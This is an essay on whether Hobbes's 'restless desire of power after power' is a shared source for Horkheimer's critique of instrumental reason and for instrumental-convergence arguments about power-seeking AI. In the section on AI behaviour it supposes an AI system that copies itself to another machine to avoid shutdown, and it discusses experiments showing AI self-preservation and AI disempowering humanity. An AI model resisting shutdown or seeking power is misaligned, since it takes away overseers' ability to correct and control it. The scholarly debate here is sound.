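# Hobbes's "restless desire of power after power" as a source for critical theory and for arguments about power-seeking AI

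## The claim of a common origin and what would count as evidence for it

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) wrote *Leviathan* (1651), a treatise on why people need government, during the English Civil War. In its eleventh chapter, he wrote that people in general have "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which ends only when they die. Two much later ideas resemble that sentence closely enough to ask whether they come from it. One, from the critical theory that Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and their colleagues developed from the 1930s as a social philosophy, is that reason in modern society has shrunk to a tool of self-preservation. The other, from research on the risks of artificial intelligence, is that a capable AI system with almost any goal will have reason to acquire power, because power helps with almost any goal.

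Hobbes used the word "power" more broadly than most people do now. In chapter 10, *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness* in Toronto Metropolitan University's text, he defined a person's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", and he counted riches, friends, eloquence and reputation among its forms. He gave two separate reasons for wanting more of it, and a later writer may share only one of them. The first, the usefulness argument, is that power serves whatever one may later want. Someone who saves money at twenty, without knowing whether it will pay for a house or a degree, is acting on it. The second, the security argument, is that one needs more power because others can take away the power one already has. A baker content with one shop may still open a second because a rival across the street could ruin the first.

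Horkheimer (1895–1973) became director of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt in 1930 and led it in exile, mostly in America, after the Nazis closed it. Critical theory is also called the Frankfurt School, after the city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* presents a 1937 essay of his as both a summary of his earlier work and a step towards his later critique of reason. In that essay, he described critical theory as "a human activity which has society itself for its object". For example, while a conventional study of a factory might measure output per shift, a critical theorist would also ask who gains from organising the work that way, and how the people who suffer under it could change it.

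By the 1940s Horkheimer's main target was instrumental reason, which means reason understood only as finding efficient means, not as judging which ends are worth having. A route planner, for example, finds the quickest road to the airport but doesn't assess whether the trip is worth making. *Eclipse of Reason* (Horkheimer 1947) contrasts this with an older conception on which reason also supplied truths and norms that bound everyone. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of his argument, people who reason only about means come to judge everything by its use for their own preservation. They lose any idea of what makes the thing preserved worth preserving, and self-preservation becomes "the only end left". Horkheimer and Adorno used "self-preservation" broadly, to include maintaining the ego and one's social position as well as the body. Horkheimer connected this form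 of reason with bourgeois society, his name for the society of competing private owners that replaced feudal society, and he treated Hobbes as one of its early witnesses.

The AI argument begins from a distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants only as a means to something else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. For example, a violinist and a property developer have very different ambitions, but both have reason to stay healthy and save money. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) as the idea's most prominent advocates. The instrumental goals that they and others have proposed include self-preservation, gaining resources and information, and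 keeping one's options open. Tarsney points out that many of these count as power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. A politician who collects favours before deciding how to use them is seeking power in this sense, and so is an AI system that resists being switched off so that it can finish its task.

### The claim, stated exactly

The likeness is real, because the agent in the AI argument looks for efficient means to a goal that it never questions, which is nearly the definition of instrumental reason. The philosophers Müller and Cannon noticed something close to this when they examined the AI argument. They found that the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence can go along with any goal, requires a notion of "instrumental intelligence", whereas the claim that machines may surpass us and escape our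 control requires a notion of general intelligence.

Differences between Hobbes, Horkheimer and the AI writers also affect what a common origin could amount to. Hobbes wrote about all mankind. Horkheimer wrote about a form of society that began at some point in history and that he wanted to see replaced. The AI arguments concern any sufficiently capable agent with goals, human or not. Horkheimer also criticised instrumental reason, while the AI writers use it as a modelling assumption and ask what follows.

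Critical theory and the case for expecting power-seeking AI share neither a subject nor an attitude, so the common-origin claim has to be about an argument. The claim is that both took their reasoning about power and self-preservation from Hobbes, either directly or through others who got it from him. If Horkheimer took the argument from *Leviathan* but the AI writers did not get it from Hobbes by any route, the two arguments are similar but do not have a common origin.

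Nobody appears to have made this whole claim in print. It is a hypothesis drawn from two literatures that rarely cite each other. The closest work on the AI side is *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on getting several AI agents to cooperate when they learn by trial and error in a shared environment. It quotes Hobbes's sentence about power after power and explains it by his view that desires cause all human action, which makes the ability to satisfy them central. But the part of Hobbes it presents as most obviously applicable to AI is his mechanistic materialism, the view that living things, including people, are matter in motion. The paper also appeared eleven years after Omohundro's, so although it shows that an AI researcher can find Hobbes useful, it cannot show where the argument about power-seeking came from.

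### Three possible relations and the evidence for each

A later writer could have taken the argument directly from Hobbes, taken it indirectly through other writers (perhaps without knowing it was his), or reached it independently. Which of these is true may differ between Horkheimer and the AI writers, and even from one AI writer to another.

Direct descent leaves written evidence, such as quotations, citations, reading notes and letters. The historian Carvalho (2023), in *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées*, gives the example of the instruction that Catherine II of Russia issued in 1767 to the commission that was to draft a new code of laws. At least 245 of the instruction's 526 articles came from Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws*. Sources attest that she read the book in 1754 and returned to it in 1765, when she admitted in a letter to having plundered Montesquieu without naming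 him. This example shows what full proof looks like, but Carvalho calls such a case exceptional, and we should not expect as much evidence linking Hobbes to either of his supposed heirs.

A citation alone proves much less, since a historian of astrology can cite astrologers throughout a book without taking any beliefs from them. Horkheimer certainly wrote about Hobbes, but direct descent would require that he used Hobbes's argument in his own reasoning and did not merely present it as a symptom of its period.

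To show indirect descent, one must name the intermediaries and give evidence that each read or learned from the one before and kept the argument. People often skip this work. Carvalho cites two French scholars, Arnault Skornicki and Jérôme Tournadre, who object to stories in which Machiavelli influenced Hobbes, who influenced Locke, whose thought pervaded the American Declaration of Independence. Each step sounds plausible, so a reader who accepts them one at a time ends up accepting a lineage that nobody has checked. If a chain has four independent links, each 70 per cent likely, the probability that all four are true is about a quarter.

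Evidence that a later writer resembles Hobbes independently can be that the writer used another source, or that the shared premises are so ordinary that anyone thinking about means and ends might have reached them. Hobbes is not the only possible ancestor of the AI argument. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) compares Bostrom with David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that instrumental rationality is compatible with any final end. That comparison also shows only a likeness, so it has to pass the same tests as the comparison with Hobbes.

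The historian Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, set very strict tests for influence. On Carvalho's summary, anyone who says that an earlier author influenced a later one must show that the later author studied the earlier one's works and held a truly similar doctrine, that no other author could have supplied the doctrine, and that the later author was very unlikely to have arrived at it alone. Skinner himself doubted whether anyone could ever satisfy the last condition. The Finnish historian Hyrkkänen, in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, went further and concluded that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove. Catherine's borrowings suggest that this is too pessimistic. Still, in most cases it is sensible to aim only to judge how likely descent is, and Skinner's conditions work better as a list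 of what to look for than as requirements that must all be met.

The debate over Hobbes's own influence shows how such judgements can shift. Skinner held that Hobbes's supposed influence on John Locke, the English philosopher a generation younger, failed the conditions on reading and on other possible sources. Then Felix Waldmann found a memoir, which he describes in *John Locke as a reader of Thomas Hobbes’s Leviathan*. In it Locke's close friend James Tyrrell recalled that Locke "almost always" had *Leviathan* on his table at Oxford, between about 1658 and 1667. In *Under the Influence*, published in the journal *Hobbes Studies*, Stanton and Stuart-Buttle (2024) report that followers of the political philosopher Leo Strauss quickly took the memoir as decisive. They themselves argue that Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* did answer a problem of Hobbes's, but that it makes no sense to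 read the book as a Hobbesian product.

The lack of a citation to Hobbes is only weak evidence that the AI writers' arguments don't descend from his, because many people encounter Hobbes as students and few of them later cite what they picked up there. Learning that Omohundro or Bostrom owned a well-worn copy of *Leviathan* would make descent more likely but wouldn't establish it.

### Why a shared conclusion is not enough

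A dispute over the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which Carvalho retells, shows how relying on similarity can mislead scholars about a text's origin. In 1895 the German jurist Georg Jellinek compared passages of the Declaration with passages from the bills of rights of the American states, found them similar, and concluded that the Declaration was essentially American in origin. In 1902 the French political scientist Émile Boutmy replied by comparing the Declaration with the work of eighteenth-century French philosophers, above all Rousseau, and found similarities there too, so the same method supported two different origins. Later historians have traced the text to many intellectual compromises rather than a single source.

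Shared vocabulary is even weaker evidence of a common origin. Skinner warned against crediting an old writer with a view "on the strength of some chance similarity of terminology", and the shared word "power" may well be such a coincidence. Tarsney notes that the concept of power plays little explicit role in Omohundro's 2008 paper or Bostrom's 2012 paper, and that many later researchers took it up. The wording of these founding papers is therefore less similar to Hobbes's than the wording of the later work that built on them.

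A shared peculiarity would be stronger evidence. If two pupils both write that seven times eight is fifty-six, their teacher has no reason to suspect copying, but if both write fifty-four, she might. The usefulness argument is like the correct answer, because once someone defines power as the means to future goods, it follows almost immediately that power is useful. The AI researcher Joseph Carlsmith, in a passage that Tarsney quotes, writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Anyone could arrive at the argument independently, so its presence in both Hobbes and Bostrom is very little evidence of descent.

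The security argument needs more premises: that others can take one's power away, that one cannot rely on them not to, and that the remedy is to acquire more. A later text that presented those premises in Hobbes's order would be better evidence of a common origin, especially if it also described people who would be content with moderate power if they could be sure of keeping it. It would still not be proof, because anyone who has watched an arms race could work out the same argument.

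### What the behaviour of AI systems can settle

Suppose that an AI system in a test copies itself to another machine to avoid being shut down. If it did so because it could not otherwise complete its task, the result would support the prediction that such agents seek power. But it would not show what Omohundro had read before 2008, so it would not be evidence of where he got the idea.

Failures of the prediction are just as uninformative about where the argument came from. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes it in a form strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity. If Thorstad is right, people should worry less about that argument, but its origin is unchanged. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're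 Not Risky* discusses whether current AI systems should change anyone's confidence in the classic arguments for existential risk, and the answer would not show where those arguments came from either.

*Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that the self-preservation seen in experiments on AI systems most likely reflects a statistical pattern in the training data, which is full of human self-preservation, rather than reasoning from first principles. If so, the experiments are poor evidence even for the prediction, because instrumental convergence concerns what an agent has reason to do given its goals, and a system can imitate frightened humans without any such reasoning. Even if the systems picked up the behaviour from *Leviathan* and three centuries of commentary on it, which are presumably somewhere in the training text, that would not support the common-origin claim, which is about where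 the argument came from. Omohundro and Bostrom had published their argument years before anyone built the systems in those experiments.

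## What Hobbes's text argues

Hobbes developed his political philosophy over more than a decade. According to Michael Oakeshott's *Introduction to Leviathan* (2000), he finished *The Elements of Law* in 1640 but did not publish it until 1650, and he published *De Cive* in 1642 and *Leviathan* in 1651. In *Leviathan*, the sentence about power after power is one step in an argument that starts in chapter 6 with the motions of the body and ends in chapter 17 with the creation of a state. A later writer could have adopted the whole argument or only a step or two, so it matters what each step adds.

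### From appetite to power

In *Leviathan* (1909 edition), Hobbes divided the motions of animals into two sorts. Vital motion, such as breathing and the circulation of the blood, goes on throughout life without thought. Voluntary motion, such as walking or speaking, starts from a thought of where to go or what to say. He held that voluntary motion begins inside the body with motions too small to see, which he called "endeavour". Endeavour towards something is appetite or desire, and endeavour away from something is aversion. He meant that these are literally motions, and he mocked university philosophers for calling them motions only metaphorically. On this view, when a hungry man sees bread, something in him begins to move towards it before he lifts a hand.

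Hobbes argued that people call good whatever they desire. He wrote that "good" and "evil" are "ever used with relation to the person that useth them", and that nothing is good simply in itself. People can get a common standard only from a state, or from a judge they agree to accept. Reason therefore does little to determine what people pursue. In chapter 5 Hobbes defined reason as reckoning, like adding and subtracting, and in chapter 8 he compared thoughts to "Scouts, and Spies" that go out to find the way to what a person desires. This view of reason is close to what Horkheimer later called instrumental reason, although Hobbes also thought that reason leads everyone to the same conclusions about peace.

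In chapter 6, Hobbes wrote that a few appetites, such as hunger, are inborn and the rest come from experience. He argued that because the body is always changing, the same things cannot always cause the same appetites in one person, and it is even less likely that everyone will want the same thing. He did not draw a conclusion about power from this variation in that chapter, but it helps to explain his later interest in means that serve many ends.

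In chapter 10, Hobbes defines power as the present means to a "future apparent Good". He explains "apparent" good in chapter 6. Someone deciding what to do follows the likely consequences as far as he can see them, and Hobbes calls the whole chain an apparent good if the good in it outweighs the evil. Power is therefore the means to whatever a person will judge worth having, even if the judgement is wrong, so a gambler's savings are power even though he is going to lose them at cards.

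Hobbes distinguished natural power from instrumental power. Natural power is outstanding ability of body or mind, such as strength, prudence or eloquence. People acquire instrumental power, such as riches, reputation and friends, through their natural abilities or by luck, and can use it to acquire more. He compared the growth of power to fame, which increases as it spreads, and to the motion of heavy bodies, which speed up the further they go. A reputation for power, for example, attracts people who need protection, and their support is further power. But he didn't think that every gain makes its owner safer. Riches are power when their owner is generous with them, because generosity wins friends and servants, but otherwise they expose him to envy "as a Prey".

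Chapter 11 adds an account of happiness, or "felicity". Hobbes denied that there is a greatest good of the kind the old moral philosophers had written about, a final aim that would leave the mind at rest. He wrote that someone whose desires had come to an end could no more live than someone whose senses had stopped. He described happiness as a continual progress from one desire to the next, in which each success is only the way to a later one. Man therefore wants "to assure forever the way of his future desire" (Standard Ebooks, modern spelling), and not only to enjoy a thing once. Someone who has eaten well tonight, for example, also cares whether there will be food next month.

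### Why the pursuit has no end

The sentence about power after power follows directly, and Hobbes at once explained it. A man seeks more power, he wrote, because he "cannot assure the power and means to live well" that he has now without acquiring more. Hobbes said the cause is "not always" that the man hopes for a more intense delight than he has already had, or that he cannot be content with moderate power. He thus allowed that some people do have these motives, but he offered insecurity as the reason that holds even for someone who would be satisfied with what he has.

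The usefulness argument was already complete before that sentence. People go on desiring future goods for as long as they live, so they will always have a reason to want some power, but it doesn't follow that they will always have a reason to want more. A fixed stock of means can satisfy desires that keep returning. If a farm feeds a family each year and nobody can take it away, the family's returning hunger is no reason to buy another field. More expensive tastes might give them a reason, but not everyone acquires such tastes. Seeking power also takes time away from enjoying the ends it serves.

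In chapter 11 (Standard Ebooks' text), Hobbes gives an example that fits this reading. Kings, who have the most power, still work to secure it, at home by laws and abroad by wars. Once they have done so, new desires follow. Some kings want fame from new conquests, but others want ease and sensual pleasure, or admiration for their skill in some art. Desire continues, as Hobbes's account of happiness requires, but it need not be a desire for more power.

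Insecurity alone doesn't make the pursuit endless either. If bad weather were the only danger to the farm, the family could work out how much grain would see them through the worst likely winter, store that much and stop. That amount would stay fixed because the weather doesn't depend on how much they store. In chapter 13, Hobbes introduces rivals, who do react to how much the family has.

Chapter 13 starts from the claim that people are roughly equal in ability. Hobbes argued that some are stronger than others, but not by enough to be safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. This equality gives people equal hopes of getting what they want. When two of them want something that they can't both have, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. Usually they aim to preserve themselves, but sometimes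 they only want pleasure. Someone who plants, builds or holds a good piece of land can expect others to combine forces to take it, and perhaps to take his life or liberty too. The successful invader is then in the same danger from the next one.

This produces what Hobbes called "diffidence", an old word for distrust. He argued that the most reasonable way for anyone to make himself safe is "anticipation", which means striking first. He should use force or trickery "to master the persons of all men he can", until he sees no other power great enough to endanger him. Hobbes added that this is no more than self-preservation requires. The stopping point depends on other people's power, so a man who masters ten neighbours has to start again if he finds that eleven others have joined together.

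### Two neighbours: an illustration

A numerical example, not Hobbes's own, shows how this works. Anna and Ben are neighbours who each hold 10 units of power, which might be land, weapons or friends who would fight for them. Suppose each neighbour's chance of keeping their power equals their share of the total, so both start with a 50 per cent chance. Anna has no use for more than 10 units, but she would like to be 80 per cent sure of keeping them. She needs 40 units against Ben's 10, because 40 is 80 per cent of their combined 50.

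Ben has lost nothing, but his chance of keeping his 10 units has fallen to 20 per cent. If he also wants an 80 per cent chance, he needs 160 units, which would be 80 per cent of their combined 200. That leaves Anna with a 20 per cent chance, and she needs 640 to get back to 80 per cent. In general, a person who wants a chance *p* of keeping a holding needs *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much as the other person has, which is four times as much for an 80 per cent chance.

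The two chances add up to 100 per cent, so the neighbours can't both have more than 50 per cent, whatever they hold. If both would accept 50 per cent, they could stop at 10 units each. If both insist on even 51 per cent, neither can be satisfied for long. Their tastes haven't changed. Each wants 10 units because they are useful, and would be happy with those if they were certain to last. They seek the other 630 because they are insecure.

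The result depends on the assumption that whatever protects one neighbour endangers the other. If Anna could build a wall that kept Ben out but was useless for attacking him, and Ben could do the same, both could be safe. Hobbes ruled this out in chapter 13, where he wrote that people who stood only on their defence could not survive for long. He gave little evidence for this claim, which is as much about weapons and walls as about human nature. Someone who thinks defence is usually easier than attack can accept the rest of the chapter and still expect the race to stop.

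In another respect the example is milder than Hobbes's own account, because it makes the richer neighbour much safer than he thought anyone could be. Even when Anna has 640 units and Ben has 160, Ben could still kill her in her sleep. The example also leaves out attacking first, the option Hobbes considered most reasonable. When Anna has 40 units and Ben has 10, she could take his 10 and remove the danger. Ben can see this coming, so he has a reason to attack before she reaches 40.

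### The earlier version in *The Elements of Law*

In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes had built the comparison with other people into the definition of power. Chapter 8 starts from a list like the later one, with abilities of body and mind, riches, authority, friendship and good fortune. Because one man's power resists and hinders the effects of another's, Hobbes concluded that power simply is "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. By this measure, if Anna and Ben hold 10 units each, neither has any power. If Anna holds 40 against Ben's 10, she has 30. If both then reach 1,000, they again have none.

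On that definition, not everyone can have power, and anyone who wants it has to get ahead and stay ahead. In chapter 7 of the same book, Hobbes similarly wrote that as people gain more riches, honours or other power, their appetite "continually groweth more and more". When they reach the top in one kind of power, they turn to another, as long as they think themselves behind anyone in it. His examples were the Roman emperors Nero, who took up music and poetry, and Commodus, who took up fighting as a gladiator. In chapter 9, he compared life to a race that has "no other goal, nor no other garland, but being foremost". Happiness is continually passing the next person in front, and leaving the course is death. He warned that the comparison does not hold in every point.

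In *Leviathan*, Hobbes no longer defined power in general as an excess over other people's power. He defined it as present means to future goods, which two people can gain together, as two farmers do in a year of good harvests. Comparison with others remains in several places. Natural power is an "eminence" of the faculties, which implies standing above other people. In chapter 17, Hobbes wrote that the number of people who must join together to be secure depends on "comparison with the Enemy we feare". The race for power follows almost from the meaning of the word in *The Elements of Law*, but in *Leviathan* Hobbes had to argue for it, and his main premise was danger from other people.

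This difference helps sort Hobbes's possible intellectual heirs. A writer who treats power as the ability to achieve many different ends is closer to *Leviathan* than to the earlier book. That definition alone doesn't imply an endless pursuit of power, so the writer also needs an argument like the one in chapter 13.

### Is the desire insatiable by nature?

Scholars disagree about whether Hobbes thought that people are insatiable by nature or that insecurity forces them to behave as if they were. Leo Strauss is the best-known source for the first view. He argued in *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes* (1996 edition) that Hobbes's ideas came from his own knowledge and experience of human nature, not from tradition or science. If so, the argument does not really rest on the physics of appetite in chapter 6, and the pursuit of power must be rooted in what Hobbes thought people are like. A reader's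 summary on Goodreads lists two such roots, vanity (a desire for superiority over others), which leads to evil, and the fear of violent death, which leads to good and justice.

Vanity alone would explain the endless pursuit, even without insecurity. People who enjoy being above others can lose that pleasure whenever someone catches up, and there is usually someone else to overtake, so even a safe and wealthy man who cares about rank has a reason to want more. The race in *The Elements of Law* supports this reading, and so do some passages in *Leviathan*. Hobbes wrote in chapter 17 that man's joy consists in comparing himself with other men, and that he "can relish nothing but what is eminent". In chapter 13 he named glory as one of the three main causes of conflict. Competition makes people attack for gain, distrust for safety, and glory over trifles, such as a word, a smile or a different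 opinion.

But Hobbes himself attributes the desire of power after power to insecurity. Chapter 13 also describes people whom vanity does not drive. They would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but because others take pleasure in conquest and pursue it "farther than their security requires", they too must increase their power by invasion or they will not survive for long. If everyone were insatiable, there would be no such people. In chapter 8, Hobbes describes a man with no great passion for riches, knowledge, honour or any other power. He considers such a man possible, though dull and with little imagination or judgement. In chapter 11, he says that the desires for ease and for knowledge both incline people to obey a common power, which would be odd if they wanted power above all.

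Hobbes's texts can support both readings because he changed the order of his argument between 1640 and 1651. In chapter 14 of *The Elements of Law*, he moved from equality straight to the "vainly glorious", who hope for superiority even over people who are stronger than they are. They may attack moderate people, who ask only for equality, and "from hence" comes the general distrust among mankind. Hobbes introduced competition for the same things two paragraphs later. He concluded that "the greatest part of men", through vanity, comparison or appetite, provoke the rest, who would otherwise be content with equality.

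In *Leviathan* (1651), competition for the same things comes first, and distrust grows out of it. Hobbes concludes that striking first is reasonable before he mentions people who enjoy conquest, of whom he says only that "there be some", and he introduces glory after that. His argument would therefore work, though less strongly, if nobody were vain, as long as people wanted things they could not share and had no way to be sure of each other. Strauss's emphasis on vanity fits *The Elements of Law* (1640) better than *Leviathan*, which contains the "power after power" sentence.

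The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* treats the vainglorious as a minority whose presence leads others to defend themselves in advance. It also reports a continuing dispute over what Hobbes thought was wrong with us. On one reading, passion overrules people's calmer judgement. On another, they are short-sighted about their own interests. On a third, shared by many game theorists, they are fully rational but caught in a situation where what is best for each is bad for all. Only on this third reading would perfectly sensible people behave as chapter 13 describes.

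The best reading of *Leviathan* seems to be that insecurity explains why everyone seeks power without end, and that some people's vanity makes the insecurity much worse. Hobbes's claim about "all mankind" can rest on insecurity, because a few aggressive people are enough to threaten everyone, but not on vanity, because he allowed that some people have little of it. Hobbes gave no numbers, but to illustrate his point with some again, if one stranger in twenty is a would-be conqueror and nobody can tell which, someone who meets twenty strangers in a year has about a 64 per cent chance of meeting at least one. Treating all twenty as harmless would be reckless.

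One difficulty for this reading is Hobbes's statement that the desire ends only in death. If insecurity causes the desire, safety ought to end it sooner. Part of the answer is that a living person always has future desires and so always wants some power, even when there is no need for more. Hobbes also did not think that anyone is ever completely safe. In chapter 12, he compared the man who looks too far ahead to Prometheus, whom the gods chained to a mountain, where an eagle ate his liver each day and it grew back each night. Fear of death, poverty or some other disaster gnaws at such a man all day, and he rests only in sleep. This anxiety comes from foresight, so it would trouble even someone who was not vain and had no dangerous neighbours.

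### How the same reasoning leads to a sovereign

Seeking power in this way defeats its own purpose, and Hobbes built the rest of his argument on that fact. In chapter 13 he called the condition of people without a common power a war of every man against every man. By "war" he meant the whole period in which people are known to be ready to fight, not just the fighting itself. He compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than one or two showers. Nobody farms, builds or trades by sea in such a period, because nobody can count on keeping the results. Life there, Hobbes wrote, is "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short". To readers who thought this too harsh, he pointed out that they travelled armed, locked their doors at night and locked their chests even inside their own houses, although their country had laws and officers to enforce them.

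In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that people in a condition of war have a right to do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive. Since almost anything might help, each of them has a right to everything, even to another person's body. While that right lasts, Hobbes wrote, nobody can be sure of living out a natural lifespan, however strong or wise he is. So the power people gather for safety doesn't make them safe. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes had already argued that anyone who wants to stay in this condition contradicts himself, because everyone necessarily desires his own good and the condition is contrary to it.

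Hobbes therefore thinks it is reasonable to seek peace for the same purpose that made it reasonable to strike first, which is self-preservation. His first law of nature is that everyone ought to seek peace as far as there is hope of getting it, and that anyone who cannot get it may use all the advantages of war. What a sensible person should do thus depends on what other people are ready to do. The second law is that a person should give up the right to everything when others are willing to do so too, and should keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. If the others refuse, he has no reason to give up his right, because he would only make himself their prey.

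On these terms, Anna and Ben could agree to go back to 10 units each, but one of them would have to disarm first. Hobbes used the word "covenant" for an agreement in which at least one side must trust the other to perform later. He held that, without a common power, a covenant in which neither side performs at once is void as soon as either reasonably suspects the other. He wrote that whoever performs first "does but betray himselfe to his enemy", because words are too weak to hold back ambition, avarice and anger. He recognised that some people keep their promises out of pride in not needing to break them, but he considered this generosity "too rarely found to be presumed on", especially among people who pursue wealth, command or pleasure, which he thought most people do.

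The only reliable motive Hobbes saw was fear of punishment, so someone must be strong enough to punish. In chapter 17, he argued that a small alliance is not enough, because a few extra people on either side can decide a battle, which encourages attack. A large crowd is not enough either if its members follow their own judgements, since they will get in each other's way and then fight among themselves once the common enemy has gone. A single commander for one war is also not enough, because people want security for their whole lives. Bees and ants can live together without government because, unlike people, they don't compete for honour, and their common good is the same as their private good.

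Hobbes's solution is for everyone to agree with everyone else to transfer "all their power and strength" to one man or one assembly, and to accept that ruler's decisions about peace and defence as their own. He called the ruler the sovereign, and the state created by this agreement a commonwealth or Leviathan. Chapter 10 had already identified the greatest human power as the powers of many people united by consent in one person. His remedy for the pursuit of power is therefore to give one ruler so much power that no private person can hope to match it.

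A sovereign could make it safe for Anna and Ben to stop seeking more power without giving them any. If a ruler with 10,000 units were certain to punish an attack on a neighbour, each neighbour's chance of keeping 10 units would no longer depend on having more than the other. They would still have desires and could still try to grow richer than each other, but they would not need more power than each other to survive. This is a further reason to treat insecurity as the main cause of the endless pursuit of power in *Leviathan*. If people were insatiable by nature, a sovereign could restrain them but could not make it sensible for them to choose modest bounds.

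By Hobbes's own reasoning, the covenant that creates the sovereign looks void, because the people making it don't yet have a common power to enforce it. One possible reply is that this covenant, unlike a bargain between two people, can work even if some people break it. If enough people obey, the sovereign has the strength to compel the rest, and those who obeyed first get the peace they wanted. The problem doesn't arise in quite the same way for Hobbes's other route to a commonwealth, in which a conqueror already has the power and spares people's lives in return for obedience.

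In Chapter 15, a character Hobbes called the Fool asks why people should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit them. Hobbes answered that keeping it is in one's own interest if the other side has already performed, or if a power exists to make it perform. He added that a breach that turns out well by luck was still a foolish risk, because people should judge an action by what they could foresee. Even when defending justice, then, he argued that it is a means to self-preservation, not that breaking covenants is wicked whatever the result.

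Few later readers have accepted Hobbes's absolute sovereign. He wanted the sovereign's authority to be unlimited and undivided because he expected every dispute about a limit to risk another civil war. Locke replied that people would be better off in the state of nature than under the arbitrary power of such a ruler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another difficulty. Hobbes allowed subjects to resist when their lives are in danger, and he held that they owe no obedience once the sovereign stops protecting them. If each subject may judge whether the protection is good enough, it is hard to see how they have left the state of nature. Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary of Hobbes, called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism" on these grounds.

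The security argument still applies to sovereigns, who have no common power above them, and Hobbes did not propose one. He wrote that kings are always in "the posture of Gladiators", with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another, and that they keep forts on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. He regarded this as tolerable because kings who arm against each other also protect their subjects' work, so their hostility doesn't cause the misery that war between individuals does.

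## What Horkheimer's essays say about Hobbes

Horkheimer discussed Hobbes at length in a short book of 1930 and more briefly in an essay of 1936. In the early 1940s he published an essay on the decline of reason in English and German, and he named Hobbes in the German version. These works deal with self-preservation, competition and domination, so he had many occasions to use Hobbes's argument that insecurity makes people seek power without end. Whether he used that argument or treated Hobbes mainly as evidence of how people thought when bourgeois society was new matters for the common-origin claim.

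### Hobbes as a philosopher of the rising bourgeoisie

Horkheimer's *Beginnings of the Bourgeois Philosophy of History* (1930), translated into French as *Les débuts de la philosophie bourgeoise de l'histoire* (2010), has chapters on Machiavelli, Hobbes, utopian writers and the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico. In the foreword, Horkheimer wrote that the problems these thinkers raised all came from one historical situation, in which bourgeois society was freeing itself from the feudal system. Hobbes lived through the last stage of that struggle in England. He was a monarchist who taught the exiled future Charles II, but he also came to accept Cromwell's republic. Horkheimer concluded that Hobbes had dedicated his science to whichever political power was strongest.

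Horkheimer's main objection was to Hobbes's method. Hobbes had compared the state to a clock, which one can understand only by taking it apart and examining each wheel. He proposed to do the same to the state in thought, and the parts he found were individual people. Horkheimer complained that Hobbes gave these isolated individuals fixed properties, like those of inorganic bodies, and then used them to explain every change in law, morality and religion. Horkheimer thought that human nature itself changes with the way people make their living. He argued in the chapter on Machiavelli that no medieval guild master had the character of a modern entrepreneur, because nothing in a guild master's life could have formed it. If so, Hobbes was wrong to attribute the desire of power after power to "all mankind".

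This objection works better against some readings of Hobbes than others. If people seek power without end because they are vain or greedy, it matters a great deal whether a medieval guild master was vain or greedy. The security argument requires only that he wanted to keep what he had and knew that others could take it from him.

Horkheimer described Hobbes's state of nature in terms close to those of chapter 13 of *Leviathan*. In this state, life is the highest good and death the worst evil, and the isolated individual has an unlimited appetite and fears everything other than himself. Fear makes people want security, and to get it they agree to give up their unlimited liberty. Horkheimer called the social contract a compromise between our unlimited aggressiveness and our infinite anguish.

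That summary leaves out the step that produces the endless pursuit of power. In *Leviathan*, frightened people first seek safety by gathering more power and striking before others do. This fails, which gives them reason to make peace. Horkheimer went directly from fear to the contract. He also treated unlimited appetite as a fact about people separate from fear, although Hobbes had used insecurity to explain why even people with modest appetites keep seeking power. In Horkheimer's version, the neighbours Anna and Ben would want everything from the start, become afraid and sign an agreement without racing each other for power.

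Horkheimer's chapter on Hobbes quotes chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, but not its sentence about power after power. In the passage he quoted, Hobbes says that if a theorem about the angles of a triangle had threatened the interests of rulers, they would have burned all the geometry books they could. Horkheimer took the quotation from a book on Hobbes by the German sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies, so it doesn't show that he had read chapter 11 himself. He probably had, since he listed *Leviathan* among the works he was considering.

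### What Horkheimer valued in Hobbes

The geometry passage interested Horkheimer because it concerns ideology, by which he meant false ideas that dominate a society and help to keep it as it is. Hobbes thought priests had invented or spread such ideas to gain power and money. In *Behemoth*, his dialogue on the English Civil War, one speaker explains that priests used Aristotle's obscure doctrine of "separated essences", beings without bodies, to support their teaching about the soul after death, a teaching that brought them obedience and income. Hobbes wanted the new state to take over these methods. He thought universities that had trained preachers to defend the Pope should now teach young men why they ought to obey the sovereign.

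Horkheimer credited Hobbes and the Enlightenment with being the first in modern philosophy to raise the problem of ideology, but he thought they had solved it badly. They explained religion by the motives of individual priests instead of asking what kind of society produced it. He also thought they had got the motives wrong. He wrote that the drive for gain Hobbes attributed to medieval priests and nobles develops only with bourgeois society. Hobbes had seen that drive in his own time and projected it back onto an earlier one.

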